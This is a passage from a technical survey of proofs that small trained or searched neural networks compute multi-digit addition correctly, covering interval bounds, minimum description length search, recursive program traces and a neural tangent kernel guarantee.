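- h₁′ = tanh(0.25(a + b) + Z − 0.7)
- h₂′ = tanh(−2.25(a + b) − 8.75Z + 3.5)

The output is 1 if Y = 4h₁′ + h₂′ + 1 is positive, and 0 otherwise.

The invariant is that Z lies between −0.058 and 0.015 when there is no carry, and between 0.21 and 0.283 when there is one. A hidden state of zeros gives Z = 0, which is in the first interval. Anselmi calculated where each interval goes:

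| Carry in | a + b | Next Z | Y | Sum bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.0115 to 0.0061 | at most −0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.0487 to −0.0380 | at least 0.068 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.2150 to 0.2760 | at most −0.46 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.0510 to −0.0351 | at least 0.11 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2262 to 0.2766 | at most −0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2164 to 0.2443 | at least 0.046 | 1 | 1 |

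The two units can move Z in opposite directions, so its largest or smallest value may occur inside an interval instead of at an endpoint. Anselmi therefore also checked the turning points. Every new value of Z falls in the right interval, and every Y has the right sign.

The smallest margin is 0.005, thousands of times larger than 32-bit rounding errors. But in a 16-bit format with eight significant bits, neighbouring numbers between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, which is more than the margin, so someone using that format would have to check the rounding errors separately.

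The proof covers the hand-rounded weights and all weights close enough to them, but Anselmi does not calculate how close they must be. In one of the trained networks he lists, the input and recurrent weights and their constants differ from the rounded values by up to about 0.03. He tested the trained weights on all pairs of numbers up to 14 bits long, 110,000 random sums of 250 or 1,000 bits, and specially chosen sums of up to a million bits, and found no errors. These tests are strong evidence that the trained weights are correct, but they do not prove it for every length, as the proof does for the rounded weights.

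Anselmi also concludes that suitable training inevitably reaches an exact network, because the exact ones fill whole regions of the space of weights. This makes it possible for training to reach an exact network, but does not show that it will. When he trained on only 16 sums, he had to change the search method, and the loss took more than 300,000 passes to reach zero.

The same approach can be tried on any small recurrent adder:

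1. Run the network on long runs of propagating columns, with and without a carry, and record the range of hidden states for each carry.
2. Widen both ranges slightly.
3. For each range and each of the four possible columns, calculate bounds on the next hidden state and the output. Interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number, can include the rounding errors.
4. Check that the next state always lies in the right range and that the output is always right.

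If the check fails, the ranges may be badly chosen, or the network may have a real fault. The failing case shows which combination of carry and column to examine. With many hidden units, simple ranges may be too crude, because they include combinations of values that never occur together.

### A network small enough to prove by hand

The adder in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* has a much shorter proof. The researchers searched for the network G with the lowest total description length, the objective introduced in the section on training:

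|G| + |D:G|

The first term, for the network itself, includes every unit, connection and weight, and the function each unit applies. A unit that passes on its total unchanged adds no bits for its function. The sigmoid, ReLU and floor (rounding down to a whole number) functions add 4 bits each, and a sharp step adds 8. The second term, for the training answers D, is zero when the network predicts every answer with certainty.

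In the paper's code for fractions, a weight of 1/2 takes 7 bits and a weight of 499/1000 takes about 40.

The researchers used an evolutionary search to look for the best network. It kept 250 populations of 500 networks each, and the populations occasionally exchanged members. All the networks began without hidden units. At each step, the program compared two networks from a population and replaced the one with the worse score with an altered copy of the other. An alteration could add or remove a unit or connection, change a weight, or change a unit's function. The search ran for 25,000 generations, and the researchers repeated it with three random seeds.

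The best network scored 100% on the 62,500 larger pairs mentioned in the section on structured tests, whether it was trained on the 100 pairs of numbers up to 10 or the 400 pairs up to 20. For comparison, plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs were trained in 84 configurations, three times each. The best of these scored 74.9% with 100 training pairs and 79.4% with 400. The scores are percentages of correct output bits, so the share of sums these networks got entirely right may have been much lower.

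This is a large gap, but gradient descent can do better than 79.4%. The standard networks trained for only 1,000 passes through the data, and Anselmi's two-unit network, also trained by gradient descent, made no errors in much harder tests.

The network that evolved from the 400 pairs has three units besides its two inputs. Let c be the carry unit's value from the previous column:

- The total unit computes t = a + b + c.
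- The carry unit computes c′ = floor(t/2).
- The output unit computes t − 2c′.

The proof is by induction, which means showing that the first column is right and that whenever one column is right, the next one is too. In the first column, c is 0, which is the correct carry. Suppose the correct carry arrives at some column. The total unit then holds the column's true total, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Half of that, rounded down, is 0, 0, 1 or 1, which is the correct carry out. The output is 0, 1, 0 or 1, which is the correct sum bit. The next column therefore also receives the correct carry, and the argument repeats for as many columns as the numbers have.

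This network is the one-unit adder from the start of the section with floor in place of the sigmoid. Floor makes the proof easy because every value in the network is a multiple of 1/2, which computers store exactly. No value decays or needs rounding, so there are no margins to check. But floor(t/2) is the textbook formula for the carry, and the researchers had put floor on the list of available functions. Floor's slope is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent could not have trained this network.

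How readable the network is depends as much on its size as on its functions. A person can follow three units through all four totals, but a network with hundreds of units could be unreadable even if it used floor functions.

Any weight from 1/2 up to just under 2/3 gives the right carries. The network's weight is exactly 1/2, and with a slightly smaller one it would fail to carry when the total is 2. This proof, unlike Anselmi's, therefore does not extend to all networks with nearly the same weights. The objective favours 1/2 because it has a short description.

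The researchers tested the importance of the |G| term on the task of predicting strings of n a's followed by n b's. With |G|, the search produced a network with one hidden unit that was correct for every n. Without it, the same search produced one with 126 hidden units that overfitted the training data. They did not repeat this comparison for addition.

Even with a good objective, the search may also fail to find the network that scores best on it. On strings with two kinds of matched brackets, a hand-built network scored 147,804 bits, which was better than the 148,497 bits of the best network the search found.

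### Recursion as a way to make the check finite

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017), Cai, Shin and Song proved a trained network correct on decimal addition by running it on a finite set of sums. This works because they changed the training traces so that the network's hidden state never has to last for the whole sum.

Their network is an LSTM that controls a scratch pad with four rows, for the two numbers, the carries and the answer. Each row has a pointer. At every step, the network receives the four symbols under the pointers and the name of the small program it is running. It then either calls a program or returns from the current one. The design comes from the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which Reed and de Freitas introduced in 2016.

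In the recursive traces, a program called ADD does three things:

1. It calls ADD1, which writes the answer digit for the current column and, if needed, puts a 1 in the carry row of the next column.
2. It calls LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers one column to the left.
3. It calls ADD again.

The original traces had a loop instead of the third step, so ADD stayed active until the sum was finished. The hidden state resets to zero whenever a program starts. With the loop, ADD's hidden state carries information through the whole sum, and nobody can list all the values it might take. With recursion, each call to ADD starts from the same hidden state, runs for a limited number of steps and involves only two neighbouring columns. Any carry between calls is a digit on the scratch pad, so it cannot degrade.

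There are therefore only finitely many sequences of inputs that the network can receive within one call. Cai and colleagues worked out these sequences and constructed 20,181 sums that produce all of them. If the network takes the same steps as the correct program on these sums, it does so on sums of any length. So many sums are needed because two columns of decimal digits and an incoming carry already allow 10⁴ × 2 = 20,000 combinations. In binary there would be only 32.

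The network learned from 200 traces with numbers of up to three digits and passed all 20,181 checks. The proof assumes that both numbers have the same length and no leading zeros, though Cai and colleagues say a somewhat larger set of sums would remove these restrictions. A version trained with the loop also added numbers of up to 5,000 digits correctly, but that result could not be extended to every length.

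In another experiment, they trained both versions on only five one-digit sums. The recursive version correctly added long numbers made up of those same columns, but the version with the loop failed.

This check has an advantage over interval calculations because it runs the trained network itself, so its results already include any rounding errors. The same symbols and starting state produce the same numbers each time, as long as the software and hardware perform the operations the same way. The proof still depends on the scratch pad, pointers and call mechanism working correctly, and on the list of cases being complete.

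One objection is that the traces supply much of the algorithm, since they show the network when to write a digit, carry, move and start again. Papazov and colleagues describe such call and return markings as stronger supervision than showing a learner only the actions on the grid. The network still has to learn the 200 cases of column addition and apply the sequence of calls correctly. But many of those cases may have appeared in training, because 200 traces of up to three digits contain as many as 600 columns in total.

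The objection counts against a claim that the network discovered column addition, but not against the proof, which compares the network's behaviour with the correct program however the network learned it. The reliance on traces does limit where the method applies, because a network trained only on answers has no natural points at which to reset its state. Cai and colleagues hoped that partial or non-recursive traces would be enough in later work. They also found, with sorting, that small changes in how a trace is written can make the check much harder.

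### A guarantee about training

The proofs so far are about networks that have already been trained. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* instead proves that training will succeed with high probability, though only for an idealised kind of network.

The network has two layers of weights with ReLU units between them. As the number of units tends to infinity, neural tangent kernel theory gives the result of training. In this limit, across random choices of the initial weights, the trained network's output for any given input follows a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the training examples.

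The training examples are separate instructions instead of sums. They encode the two alternating operations from the section on structured tests. Each column has four instructions, which the paper calls templates:

- If the bits are 0 and 1, write 1.
- If the bits are 1 and 0, write 1.
- If the bits are 1 and 1, record a carry.
- If there is a recorded carry, move it to the next column, or keep it if this is the top column.

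Adding two 10-bit numbers takes 40 templates, although there are about a million possible pairs. The network receives each template as a vector at right angles to all the others. During an addition, several columns match a template at once, and the input is the scaled total of the matching vectors. The theorem is needed because training did not include such combinations.

For each output bit, a matching template that sets the bit adds a positive amount w₁ to the mean output. Each template that would set the bit but does not match adds w₀, which is negative or zero. When the bit should be 1, at most one such unmatched template can lower the mean, and w₁ is always larger in magnitude than w₀. The mean is therefore positive when the bit should be 1 and zero or negative when it should be 0. For 10-bit numbers with a match in all ten columns, the formulas give w₁ ≈ 0.19 and w₀ ≈ −0.026.

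A single network can still be wrong because its output varies around the mean. In the same example, the standard deviation is about 0.06, more than twice the size of w₀. The paper's solution is to train many networks independently, average their outputs and round the result to 0 or 1 after each step. The number of networks needed for a given probability of success grows with the square of the number of bits.

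The researchers checked the calculations numerically for numbers of up to 10 bits, using the formula for the mean rather than training networks to add. The finite networks they did train, with 50,000 hidden units each, learned only to rearrange bits. Addition needs many more networks, and they did not have enough computing power for it.

The guarantee applies to one width at a time. Longer numbers need more inputs, more templates and new training, because each column has its own templates and the network learns nothing about one column from another. The templates also spell out the algorithm at least as fully as recursive traces do. The theorem adds a proof that a network trained by gradient descent can learn instructions one at a time and then carry out several of them together without error.

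### What each proof covers

| Network | What the proof establishes | What it applies to | Lengths | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tanh units | Every sum is right | Trained weights after rounding by hand | All | Real numbers, with a margin for rounding errors |
| Minimum description length | Every sum is right | The network that the search produced | All | Exact whole and half numbers |
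| Recursive program (decimal) | Every step matches column addition | The trained controller, with its scratch pad and resets | All, for numbers of equal length | The computer arithmetic used in the check |
| Infinitely wide networks | Training gives the right answers with high probability | The average of many idealised networks | One fixed width | Real numbers, with outputs rounded after each step |

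Only the second and third rows apply to a network exactly as training or search left it. In both, a discrete part of the design (floor in one, written digits with a reset in the other) keeps small errors from passing between columns. Anselmi's network has no such part, so its proof needs margins, but the network is the closest of the four to an ordinary recurrent network trained on answers.

The theorem in the last row cannot certify a particular ensemble of trained networks. Its probability applies across many random starts, so someone with one finished ensemble would still have to check it. At 10 bits, testing every pair of inputs would be easier than applying the theorem. The theorem is more relevant to why training can find an exact adder at all, which the other three proofs do not explain.
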